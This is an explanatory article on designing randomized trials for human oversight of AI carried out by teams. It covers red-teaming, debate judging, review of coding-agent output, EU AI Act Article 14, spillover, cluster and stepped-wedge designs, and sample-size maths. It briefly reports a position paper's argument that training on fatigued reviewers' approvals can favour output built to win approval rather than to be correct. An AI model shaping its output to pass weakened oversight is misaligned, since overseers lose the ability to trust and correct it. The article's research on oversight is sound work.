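# Designing trials for human oversight protocols that operate through teams

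## What is a human oversight protocol, and why does its effect depend on the team?

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of an AI system as one or more people deliberately monitoring the system and intervening to reduce its risks, often within an organization. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

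A human oversight protocol is a written procedure for checking work done by or with AI. It sets out who reviews what, in which order, what they record and who makes the final decision. A hospital might have a senior radiologist audit the diagnoses that doctors make with an AI tool. A software company might have two engineers approve any code an AI agent writes. Teams often carry out these protocols, and two teams following the same protocol can get quite different results, so any test of whether a protocol works has to account for differences between teams.

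### Red-teaming, debate judging and review

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults. Red-teamers attack a chatbot mostly by writing prompts that might draw out dangerous instructions or abuse. People can do this alone or in teams, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists past exercises of both kinds. Inside companies, teams usually do it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or closely related work, and the interviewees described teams of four to fifty members. At one social media company, four colleagues each watch a different share of a keyword list. Another team discusses every day who will attack which part of an app, then reports what it found and where to fix it.

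In debate judging, people decide a question after two AIs have argued opposite sides of it. Researchers hope this will let people supervise a system that knows more than they do, because the opposing argument may expose a mistake they would have missed. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in earlier experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% of the time after it. An organization that assigns a panel to judge a debate must also decide whether the members read the transcript separately or together, whether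 they question one another, and whether a majority is enough for a verdict.

Review means checking AI work, such as a medical report, a legal summary or a piece of software, before anyone uses it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents, AI programs that plan and carry out software tasks by themselves. Checking finished code was one of several ways these developers kept control, and they found it hard. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. When a group reviews a piece of work, its members may check it together, divide it among themselves, or have one person check it and then hand it to a second.

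### What the team changes

A team's membership limits what it can find. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call red-teaming "fundamentally a team exercise" in which technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in a field consider what would happen in real use. A team made up only of engineers might never look for a regulatory problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's composition and instructions can significantly change the outcome, and warns that a team that finds nothing has not shown the risk to be low. On a debate panel, members' prior beliefs matter as well as their expertise. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) singles out contested factual questions, where judges' strong opinions can interfere with good oversight.

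The effect also depends on how members divide the work. Splitting a task lets the team cover more, but only one person checks each part, and anything outside the split may go unchecked. The keyword team that Ren and colleagues describe met to coordinate, but its discussions stayed within the assigned keywords. If two people have the same duty instead, responsibility may become so diffuse that neither acts, a risk that Gaube and colleagues identified when they worked through a hiring system with two official overseers.

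A protocol's effect also depends on rank. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, look at hospitals in England and Wales, where a team treats the patient but one named consultant is responsible. Junior members of such teams can be reluctant to share opinions, and even facts, with those above them. If an AI tool makes an error and only the most junior doctor notices, the error may well go uncorrected. People outside the team can also overrule it. One red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that managers had ordered an attack to stop because they wanted the defending side to win.

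Perhaps the least visible influence is how much each member relies on the others to check. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, explains that people who know a colleague is checking the same thing may check less carefully, a habit psychologists call social loafing. Adding checkers may therefore help less than it would if they worked independently. In the paper's calculation, if one person spots a fault 70% of the time and a second works independently, both miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases, so the pair catches 91%. A third checker raises the figure to 97.3%. In one earlier study of a simulated chemical plant, however, pairs did not cross-check significantly more of the automated decisions between them than a single person did alone.

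Cymek's own two experiments found less slackening. Participants searched blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second checker in a pair. In the first experiment, the second checker could not see what the first had marked, and nobody slackened. Pairs found about 6.4 of every 9 targets, slightly more than expected from two people searching independently, while people working alone found 3.6. In the second experiment, the second checkers did see marks, apparently from a very reliable partner. They spent clearly less time on each image than the first checkers (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but were not significantly quicker than people working alone (7.6 seconds). Pairs still found more targets than individuals did.

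The partners in these "pairs" never met. Their computers were not connected, a script produced the marks in the second experiment, and Cymek combined the partners' results afterwards. Members of a real team talk to each other, so it matters when they talk. If they discuss before anyone has formed a view, they pool what they know early, and the person who understands the risky part can point the others to it. But the others also hear the first speaker's opinion before forming their own. If everyone forms a view first, the team starts with several separate readings, but this takes more time.

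### What European law requires

Effective human oversight is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act, as shown with its 2026 amendments on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too readily, override the system and stop it.

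Article 14(5) is stricter for remote biometric identification systems, which recognize people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

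The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers. Lawmakers postponed the rules to these dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, one harmonized standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

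Article 14 does not specify how to test whether oversight is effective. A company could prove that it had appointed two trained people to confirm every match without knowing how many false matches they let through. The word "separately" suggests that the second person should not rely on the first. But the Article has no explicit rule on whether the second person may see the first's answer, and Cymek's two experiments differed on this point.

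### Why an overseer's presence is not enough

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that assigning a person to check an AI agent's work does not make the checking reliable. An agent produces plans, actions and text faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they agree more readily with an answer they saw before forming their own (anchoring).

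Mitchell and colleagues' larger claim is that, over months of use, people who hand work to an agent get less practice at that work and gradually lose the skill needed to notice the agent's mistakes. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Lisanne Bainbridge described the same "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat a tired reviewer's approvals as a sign of good work and train the system on them. This training can favour output that tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

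One objection is that people may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. They partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation can itself be wrong or anchor the user's judgment, and that no interface eliminates the fatigue of a long session.

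This is a position paper, and the evidence that people who oversee agents lose skills lastingly is still early. Some of it consists only of programmers reporting that they were bored. The narrower claim, that an overseer can be present and still miss what matters, needs much less evidence, and the chemical plant study partly supports it. Mitchell and colleagues also list remedies: overseers can record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, organizations can insert known errors to see who catches them, a second person can review consequential actions, and people who benefit from an approval should not be the ones to give it. The list draws on earlier research and includes a few new proposals, but the paper reports no trial of any of them in working teams. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, makes the general point that human oversight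 is another stage of verification, so its reliability also has to be established.

### How a randomized trial works

Suppose a company invites its teams to try a new review protocol, and the teams that volunteer catch more faults than the others. The protocol may have helped, or more careful teams may have been more likely to volunteer and would have caught more faults anyway.

A randomized trial deals with this by using chance, usually generated by a computer, to decide who follows the new procedure and who carries on as usual. The results of the second group, called the comparison group, give an estimate of what would have happened without the new procedure. Researchers measure the same outcome in both groups, preferably one they fixed in advance. Because the assignment doesn't depend on anything about the participants, careful and careless people tend to end up in both groups in similar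 proportions, and differences nobody thought to measure tend to balance too. With few participants the balance can still be poor, but statisticians can work out how large a difference luck alone would be likely to produce. Cymek's experiments each randomly assigned 62 people to one of three groups (alone, first checker or second checker) and measured outcomes that included search time and the number of targets found.

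In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as teams, instead of individuals. This lets them test a procedure that people can only carry out together, and it reduces spillover, the effect of one participant's assigned procedure on another participant.

### An example: four people reviewing an AI agent's code

In a hypothetical software company, teams of four check the code changes that an AI agent writes. They usually open each change together and discuss it immediately. Under a new protocol, each member reads the change alone and records a verdict before the team discusses it and decides. This resembles the first remedy on Mitchell and colleagues' list, except that it is meant to protect each reviewer's judgment from the other reviewers rather than from the AI's recommendation.

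The private verdict might help the team catch more faults. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four members, working alone, would notice a certain fault 40% of the time. If they read independently, all four miss it in about 13% of cases (0.6⁴), so at least one person records it in the other 87%. If instead the first to speak calls the change fine and the other three merely skim it, the team's chance of catching it stays close to 40%. Real teams would probably fall somewhere between, since colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things.

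However, a team may still approve a faulty change after one member records the fault, because that member can lose the argument to the three who missed it or to a senior colleague. The company could let a single objection block a change, but the team would then block more sound changes too. If each of the four members wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, independently of the others, the team would block about 19% of them. Members may also defend a written verdict out of pride, and some teams will fill in the private verdicts after they have talked, which is a failure of fidelity (how closely a team carried out the procedure as designed). None of this can be settled by reasoning alone, so a trial would have to count the faulty changes that teams approve and the sound changes they reject under each procedure.

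## What should be randomly assigned: cases, people, teams or organizations?

To compare its two review protocols, the software company must first decide whether to randomly assign individual code changes, reviewers, teams of four, or departments. A poor choice can hide a real benefit or suggest one that doesn't exist.

The simplest analysis of a randomized trial assumes no interference, meaning that one participant's outcome does not depend on anyone else's assignment. Formally, Yᵢ(z) = Yᵢ(zᵢ), where Yᵢ is participant i's outcome, z is the list of everyone's assignments and zᵢ is participant i's own. This assumption is usually reasonable in a drug trial, because a patient's blood pressure does not depend on which pill a stranger took.

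The assumption fails in a team. Suppose the company assigns reviewers individually, so that two members of a four-person team write private verdicts and the other two do not. If one of the writers records a fault and raises it in the discussion, all four hear about it. The team then makes a single decision, which is the outcome for every member. Comparing the writers with their own teammates will therefore show no difference in the faulty changes they approve, even if the written verdicts prevented a serious mistake.

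### The lowest level at which spillover stops

The usual solution is to find groups that contain the spillover and assign everyone in a group together. As *Estimating the total treatment effect in randomized experiments with unknown network structure* explains, if people affect only others in their own group, each person's outcome is then what it would be if the whole population had the same assignment. The more links between groups, the more biased the standard estimates become.

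Larger groups contain more of the spillover, but there are fewer of them, so chance can easily put the better ones in the same arm of the trial. The company should therefore assign the smallest unit that contains the spillover. That unit is the team if reviewers influence only their own teammates, but it may be the department or the whole firm if teams regularly swap members or copy each other's habits.

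Spillover between trial groups often makes a protocol look less effective than it is. Suppose teams catch 60% of faults under the old protocol and 80% under the new one, which has members write private verdicts. If a fifth of the comparison teams hear about private verdicts and start writing them, the comparison group catches 64%, and the measured benefit falls from 20 points to 16.

The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that hospital staff compete for limited resources such as intensive care beds, so a tool that leads some doctors to request more beds affects other doctors' patients. In the software company, teams with the new protocol might send more of their doubtful changes to the one senior engineer everybody consults. If the comparison teams then get less of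 the engineer's time and miss more faults, the new protocol will look better than it is.

Few researchers in this field have randomly assigned groups. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help, published between January 2023 and June 2026. In 189 trials the researchers assigned individual decision-makers, in 52 they assigned individual decisions, and in 11 they assigned groups of decision-makers.

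### Assigning cases within a team

The company could randomly decide, for each code change, whether the team uses private verdicts. Each team then serves as its own comparison, so it doesn't matter that some teams are more careful than others, and a handful of teams can supply hundreds of results.

This works only if the way a team handles one change has no effect on how it handles the next, and people learn. A reviewer who has written verdicts on half of the changes for a month may start forming a private opinion on the other half too. Wang and Baiocchi analyse this problem for people who make a long series of decisions, with or without an algorithm's recommendation. They define four effects at a given point in the series:

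- The immediate effect compares people who get the algorithm's help for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had help all along with people who get it for the first time.
- The global effect compares people who have had help all along with people who have never had it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the help with people who never had it. A negative value would be evidence of the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

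An organization choosing a permanent procedure usually wants the global effect, but a trial that mixes assisted and unassisted cases generally gives a biased estimate of it when habits build up. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the algorithm more often the more they have used it. Suppose decisions are yes-or-no and the algorithm is right 80% of the time. Its recommendation raises agreement by 10 percentage points at first, and constant use eventually adds another 20. Each extra point of agreement raises accuracy by 0.6 points, because agreeing is right in 80% of cases and wrong in 20%. People who always have the algorithm therefore end up 18 points more accurate (0.6 × (10 + 20)). If a trial provides it on a random half of cases, people develop only half the habit, and the measured gain is 12 points (0.6 × (10 + 10)).

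In another of their models, people trust the algorithm less each time it makes a mistake. A mixed trial then overstates the algorithm's benefit, because participants see fewer mistakes than they would if they used it all the time.

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the algorithm, some never do, some start at randomly assigned times, and some stop at randomly assigned times. In their simulations of growing agreement, the design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than a mixed trial when the simulated habit was strongest, and about 3,700 when it was weakest. The median trial in their review had 89. They also assume that decision-makers don't influence one another, so a trial of a team protocol would have to treat each team as one decision-maker, and few companies have 175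 teams.

### Forming new teams from individuals

The company could instead form new teams from randomly drawn reviewers and give each team one of the protocols, so that old friendships and rivalries can't favour either protocol. But private verdicts are partly meant to counter a team's habit of deferring to its most senior member, and a new team hasn't settled into that habit. A trial with new teams could therefore miss much of the benefit. The analysis also still has to treat each team as one unit, even though the company assigned individuals, because members influence one another as soon as they start work.

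Sometimes only one side of the comparison works in groups, for example when the company compares teams of four with single reviewers. The analysis must then allow for correlation between teammates' results, but can treat the single reviewers' results as independent. The team also uses four times as much labour, so any advantage could come from the extra people rather than from discussion. To separate the two, the company would also need a nominal panel, in which four people judge separately and the researchers combine their verdicts by a rule.

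### Assigning whole teams

Randomly assigning existing teams shows what happens when a whole team changes its procedure, which is what a manager is most likely to ask about a team like theirs. The estimate includes the effects of whatever members pass on to one another, so it can't separate the benefit of writing a verdict from the benefit of hearing other people's.

In a crossover trial, every team uses both protocols for a period each, in random order, so the company can again compare each team with itself. Averaging over the two orders removes any general change between the periods, such as an improvement in the AI agent's code, but not carry-over from the first protocol into the second period. Suppose the new protocol, private verdicts, raises a team's catch rate by 20 points, and a team that goes back to the old protocol keeps 10 of those points out of habit. Teams that start with the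 old protocol gain 20 points when they switch, while teams that start with the new one lose only 10. Half the difference between +20 and −10 is 15, so the trial understates the effect by 5 points. A break between the periods helps when the effect fades, as a drug's does, but reviewers may not forget a useful habit in a few weeks.

### Switching teams at random times

In a stepped-wedge trial, all teams start with the old protocol and switch to the new one at randomly assigned times, so no team has to return to the old one. With twelve teams, four might switch in February, four in March and four in April. *The batched stepped wedge design* recommends this design for procedures that an organization cannot withdraw after introducing them, such as training. The design also suits managers who have already decided that every team will get the new protocol. According to *Primer for clinical researchers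 on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, it is more efficient than an ordinary cluster-randomized trial because it allows comparisons within each group.

The new protocol becomes more common over time, so its effect is hard to separate from other trends. If the AI agent improves in March, teams will approve fewer faulty changes from then on whichever protocol they use, and a simple before-and-after comparison will wrongly attribute that drop to the protocol. Researchers have to estimate the general trend separately, which they can do by looking at teams that did not switch in a given month.

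But comparisons with those teams can also mislead if the effect grows with practice. Suppose private verdicts raise the catch rate by 5 points in a team's first month and by 15 in its second, and nothing else changes. Between February and March, the teams that switched in March improve by 5 points and the teams that switched in February improve by 10. An analysis that assumes a constant effect attributes those 10 points to a general trend, because under that assumption the February teams already had the full benefit. On this comparison alone, subtracting the supposed trend from the March teams' improvement makes switching appear to have lowered the catch rate by 5 points. The analysis also uses teams still on the old protocol, which reduces the error but may not remove it.

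Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, warn that assuming a constant effect can give severely misleading results. They cite a trial in which twelve Australian hospital wards stopped their weekend health services. Statisticians who reanalysed it found evidence that the effect had grown substantially from the third period after the change. Researchers can let the effect vary in the analysis, but this commonly requires a sample 1.5 to 3 times as large, and sometimes far larger. Stepped-wedge trials are also much better at detecting short-term effects than long-term ones. For a lasting effect, Kenny and colleagues suggest considering a trial in which the comparison groups keep the old procedure throughout.

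### Measuring the spillover itself

Two-stage assignment lets researchers measure spillover instead of trying to contain it or assuming there is none, as they do with all the schemes above. They first assign each group a share of members to get the new procedure, and then choose those members at random. In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined the effects that such a trial can estimate. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains why these effects matter for vaccines, which can also protect unvaccinated people.

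Suppose the software company has many departments, each with several review teams. In some departments every team keeps the old protocol. In the others, a random half of the teams switch. The results might look like this:

| Department | Teams on the old protocol | Teams on the new protocol |
|---|---|---|
| No team switches | 60% of faults caught | none |
| Half of the teams switch | 65% of faults caught | 78% of faults caught |

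The spillover effect, which is the gain for teams that kept the old protocol but had neighbours with the new one, is 5 points (65 − 60). The direct effect is 13 points (78 − 65), and the total effect on the teams that switched is 18 points (78 − 60). If the company had run an ordinary trial inside mixed departments, it would have measured only the direct effect.

*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial in Honduras that randomly assigned villages to different "dosages", meaning the share of households that would receive the programme. The researchers then randomly chose the households. They expected neighbours to influence each other within a village but not between villages. A company using this method would have to assume the same about its departments, and would need enough departments to compare. Individual assignment still wouldn't work within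 a single review team, because the members share one decision.

### The Kenyan trial of an AI clinical assistant

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomized trial at 16 primary care facilities of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior doctor to consult, provide most of the care there.

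The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o model inside the electronic medical record. It checked what the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have the tool and 51 to use the same record system without it. Each officer and their patients formed a cluster. The researchers did not assign individual patients because of the carry-over problem. An officer could not realistically use the tool for one patient and then forget what they had learned from it when seeing the next.

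The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events.

Between April and July 2025, 10,591 eligible patients agreed to take part. Agweyu and colleagues excluded 889 of them: 306 had seen officers from both sides of the trial, 570 had seen officers who were not in the trial, and 13 could not be matched to a medical record. They later removed another 254 who had seen several officers from the same side. Some of the remaining patients withdrew or could not be reached, which left 9,347 for analysis.

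Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%), so the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI. But the main result was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning that the estimated odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with the AI after adjustment. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, and the difference was not statistically significant.

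The two results can point in opposite directions because the adjusted figure takes account of differences between clinics and between officers, and the two sides had very different shares of patients at each clinic. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw officers with the AI and only 24 saw officers without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If the officers with AI happened to see more of their patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, their overall rate could be higher even if the tool helped at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics produces the same overall rates:

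| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk clinic | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 56 of 1,750 (3.2%) |
| Lower-risk clinic | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 10 of 1,250 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 66 of 3,000 (2.2%) |

The AI reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the failure rate for all clinics combined is higher with the AI. The odds ratio within each clinic is about 0.8, close to the trial's. The same thing probably happened in Kenya, though the paper does not give failure rates by clinic, and differences between individual officers may have contributed. In a further analysis, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this is weaker support than it would be if each clinic's effect had been estimated separately.

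The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it relies on a statistical model to correct an imbalance that the researchers might have reduced in advance. They assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, which kept the two groups almost equal in size, but the paper doesn't mention balancing the groups within clinics. Clinics averaged about six officers, so the researchers could have assigned roughly half of each clinic's officers to each group. Some imbalance would have remained because some officers see more patients than others.

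Other results were clearer. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate officers' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when the officers had the AI (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). The experts also judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of the 1,000 red alerts they examined. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these alerts and partly in another 57.3%, and the experts considered the officer's decision whether to follow it unjustified in 72%. The AI may therefore have had less effect on patients than it would have if officers had followed its advice more closely.

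### Was assigning officers enough?

The officers in both groups worked in the same buildings. Agweyu and colleagues considered the risk of contamination low because officers saw patients alone in consulting rooms and only those assigned to the AI could open it with their login. But they list informal exchange between officers as a limitation, since they could not fully prevent it.

Both statements are reasonable because they concern different routes. The login kept nearly all comparison officers from using the tool itself. A configuration error let some of them in, but it accounted for only 45 recorded violations. The researchers excluded the 306 patients who saw officers from both groups, about 3% of those who agreed to take part. Excluding them could bias the results, since patients who need a second officer may differ from the rest, but there were too few of them to change the overall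 results much.

Conversation is harder to rule out. An officer who learned from a red alert that a certain drug was wrong for a certain fever could mention it to a colleague over lunch. Penda Health also had regular audits and peer review, which help spread good practice. Agweyu and colleagues cite a study of an almost identical tool, covering about 40,000 patient visits in the same network. Any comparison officers who had used that tool before the trial could have kept what they learned. Nobody measured these routes. Agweyu and colleagues expect that contamination made the AI look less useful than it was, which is likely if officers mostly passed on good advice.

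Assigning whole clinics would have prevented most of this contamination, but it would have left only 16 units, ranging from 285 to 1,489 patients. The researchers had also planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it would probably have missed a modest benefit even without contamination. Assigning officers was a defensible compromise for a tool that one officer uses alone. It would not have worked for a protocol that required a second officer to confirm each prescription, because officers from both arms of the trial would constantly have had to work on the same patient.

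### An experiment that built its own teams

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, avoided shared workplaces by creating teams for a single day. In 2024 they ran online workshops at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, where employees developed ideas for real product problems. They compared individuals and pairs, each with and without AI. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist, matched at random.

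Random assignment took place separately within eight strata, formed from four business units in two regions, Europe and the Americas. This balanced the conditions across business units and let partners work at the same hours. Participants did not know that there were several conditions. The organizers told them to expect a personalized version of the workshop, and put partners in touch only once both had arrived. If one partner did not appear, the other worked alone. The researchers excluded 35 people from the analysis because they had not been randomly assigned to their condition. Latecomers had worked alone without AI, and very senior staff had worked alone with it.

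The analysis covered 791 people: 154 alone without AI, 155 alone with AI, 115 pairs without AI and 126 pairs with AI. Each person working alone and each pair submitted one solution, so there were 550 solutions to compare.

Moving people whose partner was absent could have undermined the random assignment, but it probably did little damage. Everyone in the analysis had turned up, and a randomly chosen partner's absence reveals little about the person left behind. However, R&D specialists made up about 60% of the people working alone and exactly half of those in pairs. More of them may have enrolled, or more of their commercial partners may have stayed away.

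Experts scored the solutions without knowing which condition each came from. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, people alone with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. The difference between pairs with and without AI was not statistically significant. The participants with AI had also received an hour of training in how to use it, so the results reflect the combined effect of the tool and the training.

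Participants wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% in the conditions with AI. The AI improved the ideas, but the people who used it seem to have been worse at judging them, which is directly relevant to oversight.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues had much tighter control over spillover than the researchers in Kenya. Their participants worked in separate online sessions, did not know about the other conditions and had only a day to influence one another. But most of the partners were strangers who had no shared routines and would not have to work together afterwards. The software company's reviewers do share routines and have to keep working together, so a junior reviewer who contradicts a senior colleague today will still be on the same team next month. To find out whether private verdicts help those teams,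 the company has to randomly assign its existing teams.

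## How many teams does a trial need?

Suppose the software company randomly assigns its existing teams to find out whether private verdicts raise the share of faults that teams catch from 60% to 70%. If all decisions were independent, each arm of the trial would need about 353 decisions on faulty code changes, which seven or eight teams could supply by reviewing 50 such changes each. But the same four people make all of a team's decisions, so 50 decisions by one team carry less information than 50 by unconnected people. With seven or eight teams per arm, the company would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the improvement.

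Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, start from the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent decisions per arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 0.6 and 0.7. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the protocols were equally good, 5% of trials would still report a difference. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, at 80%. The part in square brackets comes to 0.45 and reflects how much single decisions vary by chance. The result is 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 353. Smaller differences require many more decisions because the formula divides by the square of the difference. To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, each arm would need about 1,470 independent decisions.

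### From decisions to teams

The intracluster correlation (ICC) is the share of an outcome's total variance that comes from differences between groups. If teams catch 60% of faults overall, the variance of a single decision, scored 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With an ICC of 0.05, differences between teams account for 5% of that, or 0.012. The square root of 0.012 is 0.11, so the teams' underlying catch rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and roughly two thirds of teams have rates between 49% and 71%. An ICC of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of 22 points.

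The ICC determines how much a trial must grow. Let σ² be the variance of one decision and m the number of cases per team. When the company adds up a team's m scores, the variance of the total contains σ² once for each decision. It also contains ICC × σ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of decisions, because decisions by the same team tend to go the same way. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the team's average:

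variance of the average = (σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

The first factor is the variance that m independent decisions would have. The second, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, is the design effect.

With 50 cases per team and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each arm then needs 353 × 3.45, or about 1,219 decisions, which takes 25 teams. The whole trial needs 50 teams and 200 reviewers. The same calculation for other values gives these numbers of teams per arm:

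| Faulty changes per team | ICC of 0.05 | ICC of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 99 |
| 50 | 25 | 77 |
| 200 | 20 | 73 |
| No limit | 18 | 71 |

Increasing the cases per team from 50 to 200 reduces the number of teams needed by only five per arm when the ICC is 0.05. Extra cases make each team's measured catch rate more precise, but they don't reduce the risk that the better teams are assigned to one arm by chance. However many cases each team reviews, the trial needs at least 353 × ICC teams per arm. *Consort 2010 statement* (Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues, 2012), the standard for reporting cluster-randomized trials, gives the general rule that adding clusters usually raises power more easily than enlarging them.

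Only faulty changes count towards these totals, because only they give a team a fault to catch. If one change in ten is faulty, a team must review about 500 changes to supply 50 cases, unless the company plants faults.

Teams also rarely review equal numbers of changes, which reduces the trial's power. Researchers allow for this by replacing m in the design effect with m × (1 + CV²), where m is now the average number per team and CV is the standard deviation divided by that average. If teams review 50 faulty changes on average with a standard deviation of 25, the design effect rises to 4.08 and the trial needs 29 teams per arm instead of 25.

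Even a small ICC can double the number of participants a trial needs. *Effects of a facilitator-delivered, group-based school intervention to improve media literacy*, the protocol for a school trial in Colombia, started from 251 participants per arm. A pilot had suggested an ICC of 0.046, which, with groups of 25, raised the requirement to 529 per arm.

### Teams vary, and so do cases

Some teams are better than others, and some faults are harder to spot than others. A common statistical model includes both:

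log-odds of detection = baseline + protocol effect + team effect + case effect

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which here are catches divided by misses. They can take any value, so adding up the effects never produces a chance above 100%. For an average team and an average case, 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.41 and 70% to 0.85, so the protocol effect is 0.44. In the model, a strong team (+0.5) facing a hard fault (−1.2) has a 43% chance of catching it under the old protocol and 54% under the new one.

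Ignoring the team effect makes the results look far more certain than they are. If the company treated 50 decisions per team as independent when the ICC is 0.05, its standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.86, the square root of 3.45. When two protocols were equally good, the company would find a significant difference about 29% of the time instead of 5%, or about 55% of the time with an ICC of 0.2. This mistake used to be common in medicine. Campbell and colleagues cite a review that found it in 19 of 40 trials.

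How much it matters to leave out the case effect depends on how the company distributes the cases. If every team reviews different changes, drawn at random from the same stream, the formula's chance variation already includes differences in difficulty. Leaving out the case effect causes problems when many teams review the same few cases. Suppose the company plants ten faults for the teams on the new protocol and ten different faults for the comparison teams, and that catch rates for individual faults have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average difficulty of the two sets will then typically differ by about 9 points (20 × √(2/10)), almost as much as the effect the company is looking for. Adding teams doesn't reduce this error, and an analysis that allows only for variation between teams won't reveal it.

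Giving both arms the same ten faults removes that error, but those ten may not be typical. Private verdicts might help a lot with faults that one specialist would recognize and hardly at all with faults that nobody on the team understands. If the benefit varies between faults with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over ten faults can easily be 5 points away from the average over all faults (15 ÷ √10 = 4.7). The analysis therefore needs another term that lets the protocol effect vary between faults, and the trial needs more faults. Fifty would reduce the error to about 2 points.

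### When only a few teams are available

Few companies have 50 review teams. A company with twelve could put six in each arm. With 50 faulty changes per team and an ICC of 0.05, the trial would have 80% power only if private verdicts raised the catch rate from 60% to about 81%.

With so few teams, the 1.96 in the formula is also too low. Researchers have to use the same few teams to estimate how much teams vary, and they may underestimate it by chance. The t-distribution corrects for this by raising the threshold to 2.23 for twelve teams. For 50 teams it is 2.01, which adds about one team per arm to the 25. The simplest analysis is to calculate one catch rate per team and compare the two arms' rates with a t-test, which Rutterford and colleagues describe as quite robust even with a small number of clusters. More complex regression models can use information about individual cases, but they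 need more teams to work well.

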